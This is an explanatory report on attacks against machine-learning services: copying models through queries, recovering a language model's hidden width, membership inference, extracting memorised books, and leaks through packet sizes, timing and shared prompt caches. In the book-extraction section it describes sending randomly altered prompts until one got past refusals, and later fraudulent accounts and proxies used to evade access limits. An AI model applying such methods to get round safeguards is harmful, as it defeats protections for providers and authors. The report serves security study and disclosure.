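Tramèr and colleagues found a similar gap. With labels alone, extracting their logistic models took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, or 50 times as many as with probabilities. An approximate copy took fewer queries. The researchers trained a surrogate on a first batch of answers, queried the inputs for which its predictions were least certain, and retrained it. After 827 queries on average, the surrogate agreed with the original on more than 99% of the inputs tested.

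### Accuracy and fidelity

Whether 99% agreement is good enough depends on what the copy is for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two goals, accuracy (how often the copy gives the correct answer) and fidelity (how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong).

Suppose a spam filter misjudges 10 out of 100 messages. A surrogate that judges all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, while one that makes the same 10 mistakes and no others has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A competitor would prefer the first surrogate, but a spammer would prefer the second because the filter's mistakes show which spam gets through. An auditor looking for unfair decisions would also want a copy that reproduces the mistakes.

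An observer who already has plenty of suitable inputs can copy a model accurately with few queries. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues copied a model that read house numbers in photographs with 97.4% accuracy. They trained a surrogate with 95.8% accuracy using only 250 queries and a large collection of unlabelled photographs.

A larger experiment was less successful. The target was an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. For 97.2% of test images, the correct category was among its top five predictions. The researchers queried it with about 130,000 public images and trained surrogates on its outputs. The best surrogate reached 86.2% on the same measure, compared with 85.1% when they trained it on the images' existing public labels. The queries therefore spared the observer the work of labelling the images, but transferred little of the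 advantage that the original had gained from its private data.

High fidelity is harder to achieve by training. Two neural networks trained on the same data usually end up with different parameters, because training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates on the same clothing images used to train the original model, but the surrogates agreed with it on only 93.4% of test images. Even with identical starting values and the same order of examples, agreement rose only to 93.7%, because the graphics processors' calculations varied slightly. Agreement on images of random noise was about 60%. These figures apply to one dataset and one type of network, but most neural-network training involves the same randomness.

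### Recovering a neural network exactly

To get past that limit, Jagielski and colleagues calculated a network's parameters directly. Their method relies on a common type of neuron, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore made up of linear pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

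Suppose a network with one input and one neuron computes f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 6). An observer who queries it sees 0 at x = 1 and x = 2, 6 at x = 4, and 12 at x = 5. The straight lines through these two pairs of points meet at x = 3, where the neuron switches on and the slope changes from 0 to 6. The observer can therefore write the function as f(x) = 6 × max(0, x − 3). No number of queries can show whether the original multiplied by 2 and then by 3 or by 1 and then by 6. The best possible result is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original for every input but may have different parameters.

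For networks with one layer of such neurons, Jagielski and colleagues needed about 150,000 queries to recover 12,500 parameters and about 1.2 million to recover 100,000, or about 12 queries per parameter in both cases. The smaller copy matched the original on all 10,000 test images, and the larger one differed on two. The attack required raw scores in full 64-bit precision, which is far more detail than most services provide.

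It also relied on the networks being reasonably well behaved. The paper proves that some small networks are extremely hard to copy because they return zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs. When each feature can take 256 values, as in ordinary digital images, copying such a network with just twelve hidden neurons takes billions of queries. As with the filter that blocks one unknown phrase, almost every query returns the same uninformative answer.

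### How explanations leak

People often want to know why an algorithm made a decision that affects them. The EU's AI Act includes a right to explanation, and *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) gives the example of someone refused a loan by an automated system. Such an explanation can reveal much more about the algorithm than the decision alone.

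One common type of explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most affected the result. The simplest version uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly the output changes as each feature changes. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gradient of a linear formula is its list of weights, so one gradient reveals them all. In the earlier example, an explanation of any answer would be (2, −1, 0.5), and the answer itself would then give the constant. With 1,000 features, one explained answer would replace 1,001 ordinary ones.

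Gradients also reduce the number of queries needed to recover a ReLU network. The gradient is constant within each linear piece and changes when a neuron switches on or off. An observer can use binary search to find two nearby inputs on either side of a switch, then subtract one gradient from the other to get that neuron's weights, up to their sign. Milli and colleagues proved that recovering a network with one layer of h neurons takes on the order of h log h queries, however many features the input has. Without gradients, it takes about d times as many queries, where d is the number of features.

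In practice, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method that also works on other kinds of network. They trained a surrogate to match the service's gradients as well as its answers. On two standard image datasets, this reduced the number of queries by orders of magnitude. Their results assume that the service returns the gradient itself, which reveals more than a blurred picture or a short list of reasons would.

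A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed a decision, such as "you would have been approved with an income of £30,000". A lender's refusal letter would contain one if it stated how far the applicant fell short. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) develops a theory of how observers can use these explanations to rebuild a model.

A single counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear formula. Suppose the service refuses the input (−3, 0, 0) and returns the nearest input that it would have approved, which is about (−1.857, −0.571, 0.286). The difference is (1.143, −0.571, 0.286), which is proportional to the secret weights (2, −1, 0.5), because the shortest route to a flat boundary always runs in the direction of the weights. The new input also lies on the boundary, where the score is zero, so the observer can calculate the constant on the same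 scale. Without the counterfactual, the observer would need about 60 decisions to learn as much.

### The hidden width of a language model

In 2024 two groups of researchers extracted exact information about the internals of commercial language models by using a feature of how the models produce text.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which for GPT-4 contains about 100,000. The model derives these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, called the hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's hidden width, h. In the last step, the model multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed table of numbers, the matrix W:

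scores = W × hidden vector

Imagine a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two. If the hidden vector is (a, b), suppose the four scores are a, b, a + b and 2a − b. Three prompts might give these results:

| Hidden vector (secret) | Scores |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

The third row of scores is twice the second row minus the first, and any further prompt would also produce a mixture of the first two rows. The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a mixture of the others. Here it is two, the same as the hidden width, and the observer can calculate it without seeing a hidden vector. With a real model, the observer collects more rows than the likely hidden width and checks where the rank stops growing.

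Because of rounding errors, no real answer is an exact mixture of others. The observer therefore calculates how much each additional dimension contributes to the collected scores and looks for a sudden drop. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this method on six open models of known width. The estimated width was within one of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

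The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens to steer the model's output. The researchers used this feature to bring other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and corrected for the change. Rebuilding each list took many queries, so the totals below run into the millions.

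OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed that every width was correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Queries to find the width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
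| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the matrix W almost exactly. As in the single-neuron example, some ambiguity remains, because different matrices can give the same scores if the hidden numbers change to compensate. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently used the same principle and did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width, at a cost of less than $1,000. They measured a width of between 4,600 and 4,650 from nearly 6,000 lists of token probabilities. They reasoned that faulty answers had probably inflated the figure and that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two. That last step is uncertain because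 OpenAI's babbage-002 model has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two.

The width is a clue to a model's overall size. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, although some designs have many more and use only a fraction of them for each token. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and Finlayson and colleagues wrote that knowing the width would not let a rival improve its own model. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

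### Copying neural networks from labels alone

Cryptographers have been working on a harder case, where a neural network returns only a label such as "cat" or "dog". As with the linear formula, the observer looks for inputs where the label flips. In a ReLU network, the boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. The observer can work out a neuron's weights by measuring the boundary's direction on each side of many bends, then determine their sign and move on to the next layer.

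*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first method that could in theory produce a functionally equivalent copy this way. The method took several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters, but the computation needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the size of the network. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) replaced this step with one whose computation grows much more slowly, as a power of the network's size.

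An important exception to that result is a neuron that is almost always on. It produces hardly any bends, yet an observer who leaves it out gets a faulty copy. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), catching such a neuron switching off becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. The paper proposes inferring the missing weights from the behaviour of the next layer instead.

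The attacks also need a great many queries. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on a small digit classifier with layers of 64 neurons and on the image-processing layers of LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwriting.

| Target | Queries | Time | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, layer 1 | 21 million | 3 minutes | All neurons, up to sign |
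| Digit classifier, layer 2 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours | All neurons, up to sign |
| Digit classifier, layer 3 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours | 26 of 64 neurons, up to sign |
| LeNet-5, image-processing layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours | Both layers |

The newer method mainly reduced computing time and hardly changed the number of queries. An earlier method would have needed an estimated two months for the second layer of the digit classifier, mostly to work out which bends belonged to the same neuron.

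The two LeNet-5 layers have only about 2,550 weights, so the attack's 2.1 billion queries amount to about 800,000 per weight. Jagielski and colleagues needed about 12 per parameter for their simpler networks when they could see precise scores. The running times were short only because the researchers ran the target themselves. The 2.1 billion queries would take more than six years if sent one at a time to a service that takes a tenth of a second to respond, as Amazon's did in 2016. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, they would cost about $210,000.

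In September, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, reported the first complete copies of deep networks made this way from labels alone. An earlier demonstration had used an artificial network whose weights did not come from training. Ito and colleagues worked out the signs from existing measurements, without further queries. Their target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and were trained on images of digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the original for more than 98% of test inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, so the figure does not show how often the copies would agree with the originals on real pictures.

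The attack also assumes that the observer knows the network's layout and can send any numbers as input. The network must consist entirely of fully connected ReLU layers and run at high numerical precision. Few commercial services would meet all these conditions.

### What remains impractical

Nobody has published a way to recover all the parameters of a large language model through its API. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer.

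They gave several reasons why the methods for small ReLU networks do not transfer to language models. Those methods change an input by tiny amounts to find a kink in the network's output, but a language model accepts only whole tokens, so its input cannot be changed that finely. Language models also use other types of neuron and more complicated components, and their APIs return numbers with limited precision. They are also far larger than any network that researchers have copied exactly.

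The counting bound does not rule out an attack. A model with 7 billion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, contains 28 billion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token answer can carry at most about 16,600. By this count, copying the model would take at least about 1.7 million answers, which a well-funded observer could collect. However, real answers carry much less information than this maximum, and nobody knows how to calculate the parameters from them in a feasible time.

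Theorists have made some progress on that problem. Ajarra and Basu cite a 2025 proof by Liu and Moitra that an observer can learn any "low-rank" language model in polynomial time using conditional queries, in which the observer supplies the beginning of a text and sees how the model continues it. A model is low-rank if, for every beginning, its probabilities for the possible continuations are mixtures of the same limited set of patterns.

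This condition is much stronger than the one Carlini and colleagues used, which concerns only the scores for the next token. A model with a hidden width of 4,096 does not automatically satisfy the stronger condition. A polynomial-time algorithm can still require more queries than an attacker can afford, so the theorem does not establish what it would cost to copy any commercial model.

An observer who wants a useful product rather than an exact copy can avoid the problem through distillation, training another model on the original's answers. The new model is a less faithful copy, but a competitor may only need it to be accurate.

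## What can leak about training data and other users?

Copying an algorithm mainly harms its owner, but the algorithm's answers can also reveal information about the people whose data trained it. Some services also leak what their users are doing through the speed of a reply or the size of the packets that carry it.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. It is possible because a model tends to be more confident about its training examples than about similar ones it wasn't trained on. For a language model, researchers often measure this confidence as the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to each word of a text. The simplest test flags every text with a loss below a set cut-off.

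The test's true-positive rate is the share of training records that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. Raising the cut-off increases both. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for several simple tests on fine-tuned models, which have had extra training on a smaller dataset. At a false-positive rate of 10%, most of these tests had a true-positive rate of about 15%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

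Suppose an employer runs such a test on a hospital's model to check 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom were once patients there. The test would flag one or two of the former patients and 99 other people. A flagged applicant would have about a 1.5% chance of having been a patient, compared with 1% before the test. To learn anything useful about one person, the employer would need a test with a far lower false-positive rate.

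A text may also have a low loss simply because it is easy to predict. In stronger attacks, the observer corrects for this by training reference models on similar data, some with the record in question and some without it. The observer then checks which group the target model resembles more when it processes that record.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested one of the strongest attacks of this kind. They trained more than 4,000 language models, each with up to a billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in most experiments. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. When they trained the target models in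 the usual way, with a single pass through the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699.

Training on the same data repeatedly made the leak worse. For one small model, the AUC was 0.620 after a single pass through its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half the data. A hospital that trains a model many times on the records of a few thousand patients may therefore expose more about those patients than a chatbot developer exposes about web pages it uses only once.

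Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8 for membership inference attacks on large language models. Many of them compared texts from before a model's training cut-off with texts published later. An attack can tell those apart by subject matter or style without detecting membership. Hayes and colleagues note that the same attacks often do barely better than guessing in a controlled comparison.

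Even an AUC of 0.7 overstates what most outsiders could achieve. The observer in the experiment knew the target's design and training method, could train 128 similar models, and could see the loss, which chatbots do not normally reveal. But the AUC is an average, and some people's records are easier to detect than others. Examples that a model processed late in training tended to be easier to detect.

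### Purchases in a recommender's lists

A recommender can expose a customer through lists that anyone can read. Many shops show which products people bought together and update these lists as new purchases come in. Boing Boing (2011) quoted an example from researchers who studied the problem, in which a Mozart fan listens to a Justin Bieber song and the recommender's data then link Mozart and Bieber a little more closely.

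In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues showed that an observer could infer one person's transactions from changes in recommendation lists. According to *Privacy*, a set of Princeton University lecture slides, the observer only watches the lists and doesn't create fake accounts or make fake purchases. The observer must already know some of the target's transactions, perhaps from public ratings or another website.

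Suppose a customer has publicly reviewed four obscure novels. One week, the same guide to personal bankruptcy moves up the "also bought" lists of all four. Few other people are likely to have bought all four novels, so someone watching the lists can guess that this customer bought the guide.

*You Might Also Like* (Freedom to Tinker, 2011) describes tests on public data from Amazon, Last.fm, LibraryThing and Hunch, and on a recommender that the researchers built from Netflix ratings. Inferring a customer's purchase from changes in recommendation lists is less reliable for popular products, because one more purchase hardly changes their lists and many customers could have caused the change. It also fails if the observer knows too little about the customer's earlier purchases.

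A shop can obscure the changes by adding random noise to its lists. Replying to a reader of Princeton CITP's *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino agreed that noise would make the inference harder but warned that a cleverer attack might still work. Calandrino pointed instead to differential privacy, which adds noise to set a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person.

### Memorised text

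Extraction goes further than membership inference because it can recover text the observer does not have. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model's parameters store a piece of training data in some form, from extraction, where the model reproduces that text in an answer. A short match proves neither, since writers sometimes produce the same five words independently. Researchers conventionally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

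In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. They did not know what OpenAI had trained the model on, so they searched a large collection of likely training text for matches of at least 50 tokens with the model's output. The longest exact match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

Two years later, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered far longer passages. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers sent randomly altered versions of that request until one got past the model's refusals.

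They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
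| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers chose different settings for each model and reported single runs, so the table is not a ranking of the models by risk. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words before stopping at the end of the first chapter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of three other books, including George Orwell's *1984*. As a check, the researchers tested a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and every model failed to continue it.

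Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. The researchers had mainly chosen books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised by an open model, so the results for *Harry Potter* are close to a worst case. They are also weak evidence about private data, because models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in their training data, and a patient's letter usually doesn't appear as often as a famous novel. A low membership-inference score doesn't show that a text is safe from extraction, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it.

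Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application. On 9 December the method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the results do not show how much those newer models would reproduce.

#### The disputed 90%

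Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made a larger claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They used the fine-tuning services that developers sell to customers to train GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries of other books. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books, even when fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on books by other authors.

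Cooper, who also co-led the *Harry Potter* study, rejects that figure. It counts any run of five matching words, and the researchers collected 100 answers for each excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book. The summaries may also have passed on the book's wording. Liu and colleagues removed five-word overlaps with the prompt and compared the test books with unrelated books to estimate chance matches. Neither step shows how many matches a model would produce from a detailed summary of a book it had never been trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that extraction claims need this kind of comparison with text from outside the training data.

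The breakdown published by Liu and colleagues partly supports both sides. In the tests on other authors, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50, which is roughly 3% of the books' text. Yet for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of the book, far too much for coincidence. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model reproduce long memorised passages that the ordinary model does not, but the study does not show that it reproduces 90% of a typical book.

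### The size and timing of encrypted replies

Someone watching the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can't read the messages, but can usually work out their length, because encryption adds a fixed number of bytes. Chatbots also tend to stream their replies, sending each token as soon as they generate it. If encryption adds 100 bytes, the tokens "Money", " laundering" and " is" travel as packets of 105, 111 and 103 bytes. The time between packets also gives clues, since some tokens take longer to generate than others.

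McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, investigated whether these patterns reveal what a user asked about. Their observer is anyone on the network between the user and the service, such as an internet provider, a government agency or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. The observer can record packet sizes and times but cannot decrypt the packets.

The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the recorded traffic, then tested them on versions held back from training. The score combined precision, the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier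 flagged. Guessing would score about 50%. The classifiers scored above 97% on traffic from 17 of the models, and their lowest score was 71.2%.

Almost half the conversations in this test were about money laundering. Such questions are rare in real traffic, so the researchers also estimated the results if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. For seventeen models, they projected 100% precision while catching 5–20% of the target conversations.

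That projection depends on very little data. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, in which the classifier made no false alarms. A single false alarm would have implied about 4.3 false alarms for every real target conversation. If the observer caught 20% of the targets, precision would have been 0.2 / (0.2 + 4.3), or about 4%, instead of 100%. The test is too small to distinguish between these two levels of precision. McDonald and Bar Or advise a cautious reading, but they point out that a real observer could collect more training data or watch the same user over many conversations.

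#### What the fixes left open

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had responded with fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to make changes or never replied.

OpenAI and Microsoft added text of random length to each packet. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time reduced the score on OpenAI's version from 98.2% to 94.8%, but it makes replies arrive in bursts. Adding fake packets lowered the score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The researchers had picked a model on which the fixes worked poorly, and they judged that padding probably removed the practical risk from existing attack methods.

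In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of building a chatbot application and found full protection in only one. A company that builds its product on someone else's API often cannot add padding, because it would have to change how the API streams its replies. Their method recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation with medical and legal applications, including the user's question.

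That figure applies to an observer who can use the same application and record many similar conversations in advance. Zhang and colleagues also counted a reconstruction as successful if it reached 50% similarity in meaning, so a successful one could still get important details wrong. A medical questionnaire is easier to reconstruct than an open-ended conversation because its questions and answers follow a pattern.

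More recent work confirms that the leak is not limited to one topic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 interactions with ten models and identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. They also identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, so the same traffic leaks information about the algorithm. However, they ran the models on their own server and used only sixty different prompts, all from the six categories, whereas real users also ask about things that fit none of them.

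### A shared prompt cache

An ordinary customer can sometimes learn what another customer has sent by measuring how quickly a service replies. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything. Many providers cache the results of this work and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner.

Suppose a law firm sends a long draft contract to a language model. A rival with a copy of the contract could send its opening pages from another account. If customers share a cache, a fast reply suggests that somebody has recently sent the same pages, though it does not reveal who.

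For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt with the same first 95% and timed the response. They repeated this 250 times and compared the response times with those for 250 entirely new prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them, including OpenAI, shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model.

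The researchers could usually tell cached prompts from new ones. Their average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, was mostly around 0.8 out of 1. Accuracy fell towards chance as the prompts became shorter, so the method would work better on a contract than on a one-line question.

The timing also revealed the unpublished design of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Its cache worked even when two prompts had different endings. This is possible only if the model processes each token using the tokens before it and ignores those after it, a design known as a decoder-only transformer.

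Gu and colleagues could not recover a prompt they did not already know. An observer could in principle guess a prompt one token at a time, checking whether each reply was fast, but one extra cached token changed the response time too little for the researchers to detect it reliably. Each guess also entered the cache, so repeating a guess might produce a fast reply only because of the first attempt.

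#### Caches behind a shared account

At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. This protects customers who deal directly with the provider. Many developers instead use a relay, a service such as OpenRouter that forwards their requests to many models. The relay may send everyone's requests through one account. The provider then treats them as one customer and lets them share a cache.

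Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined five open-source programs for running relays. When customers shared an OpenAI or Anthropic account, all five let one customer detect another's cached prompts. The same happened on OpenRouter with 12 of the 28 model listings tested. Providers report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, so the observer did not need to time the responses.

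These exact counts also made it easier to guess unknown text. On one commercial route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive pieces of a secret they had planted in a second account of their own. The secret carried only 16 bits of information, equivalent to sixteen yes-or-no answers. The test confirms that the method can work on a live service, but a real secret would usually have many more possible continuations at each step. The text would also have to stay cached for the whole search.

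A provider can stop the leak by giving every customer a separate cache, but estimates of how much this would hurt performance vary. Gu and colleagues expected the effect to be small because different customers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. That assumption is weaker for coding assistants, which place the same public instructions before every user's request. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separate caches increased the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on one medium-sized model. They propose keeping the shared cache and delaying replies once someone has tried many different continuations of the same sensitive text. In their laboratory tests, three known attacks then did little better than guessing, although the first few guesses remain unprotected.

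Sun and colleagues suggest sharing only the public instructions and keeping everything after them separate. In their model of real requests, this raised costs by 1.7–2.5%. For this approach to work, a relay would have to pass on each customer's identity.

### Why the platform is responsible

Only the platform can fix these leaks, because users cannot change how a chatbot divides its reply into packets or who shares its cache, and people whose records are in the training data may never have heard of the service.

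In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with security that suits the risk. Its definition of a personal-data breach includes unauthorised disclosure, so an organisation may have had a breach even if nobody broke into its servers. Depending on the risk, it may have to notify the regulator and the people affected. A chatbot that reproduces a patient's letter would fit the definition much more clearly than a test that raises the estimated probability that someone was a patient from 1% to 1.5%. Text that a provider returns in encrypted form, such as a reasoning trace, can also contain personal data.

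Notifying affected users is difficult when the observer leaves no trace. Someone who records Wi-Fi traffic or watches a shop's public lists sends the platform nothing unusual, so the platform may learn that a leak was possible but be unable to tell whom it affected. Cache probing at least produces queries that the platform can log.

Memorised books create a different liability, for copyright infringement. Ahmed and colleagues describe *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which a German court held that both a model's output and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal as of January 2026. Two US judgments, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. But the judges in both cases noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

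Extraction experiments could supply that evidence, so their methods matter in court. One consideration is how easily a user can obtain the text. A reader is unlikely to spend $120 and make hundreds of requests for an imperfect copy of *Harry Potter*, but $2.44 for three-quarters of it is closer to the price of a used paperback. Cooper publicly criticised the 85–90% figure after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing it in copyright lawsuits.

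## What has been extracted from commercial language models?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of sending commercial language models millions of queries and training competing models on the answers. The disclosures describe companies collecting text, some of which the providers meant to keep hidden, rather than stealing model parameters.

### How answers become a competing model

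In distillation, a developer collects a "teacher" model's answers to many questions and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. The student sees a question and the start of the teacher's answer, then gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. For an answer of n tokens, the aim is to reduce the loss:

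loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student assigned to the teacher's first token, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second, and so on. A token assigned a 10% probability adds 2.30 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.69.

A reasoning trace is more useful to a student model than a final answer because it gives the student a method to imitate. For example, a trace that computes 23 × 47 by adding 23 × 40 = 920 and 23 × 7 = 161 demonstrates a technique that works for other numbers, while the answer 1,081 teaches only one product. A trace also contains more tokens for the student to learn from. On a hard programming problem, it may include failed attempts and checks that the finished program doesn't show. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, add that traces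 can reveal how a developer trained its model, which is one reason providers hide them.

A rival can also use the teacher to score the student's work in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. The student can then improve without copying any of the teacher's own solutions. The teacher can also write the tasks.

Developers routinely do all of this with their own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version of a large one. The accusations are that some companies did it covertly with someone else's model.

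### Anthropic's disclosures in February and June

In February OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. On 23 February, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

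MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers and to write inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This text can be useful for training, but it may differ from Claude's actual reasoning.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. One proxy ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' queries with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts sent fewer than 700 queries each on average, no more than a busy programmer might send.

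Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In a letter to senators dated 10 June, Anthropic described a larger campaign by operators linked to Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day.

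### A fault in encrypted reasoning

In August, Panfilov and colleagues reported a way to recover the hidden reasoning itself. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, but storing that text for every customer is a burden for the provider. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore sent the reasoning to the customer's software in an encrypted block. The software returned the block with the next request, and the provider decrypted it for the model.

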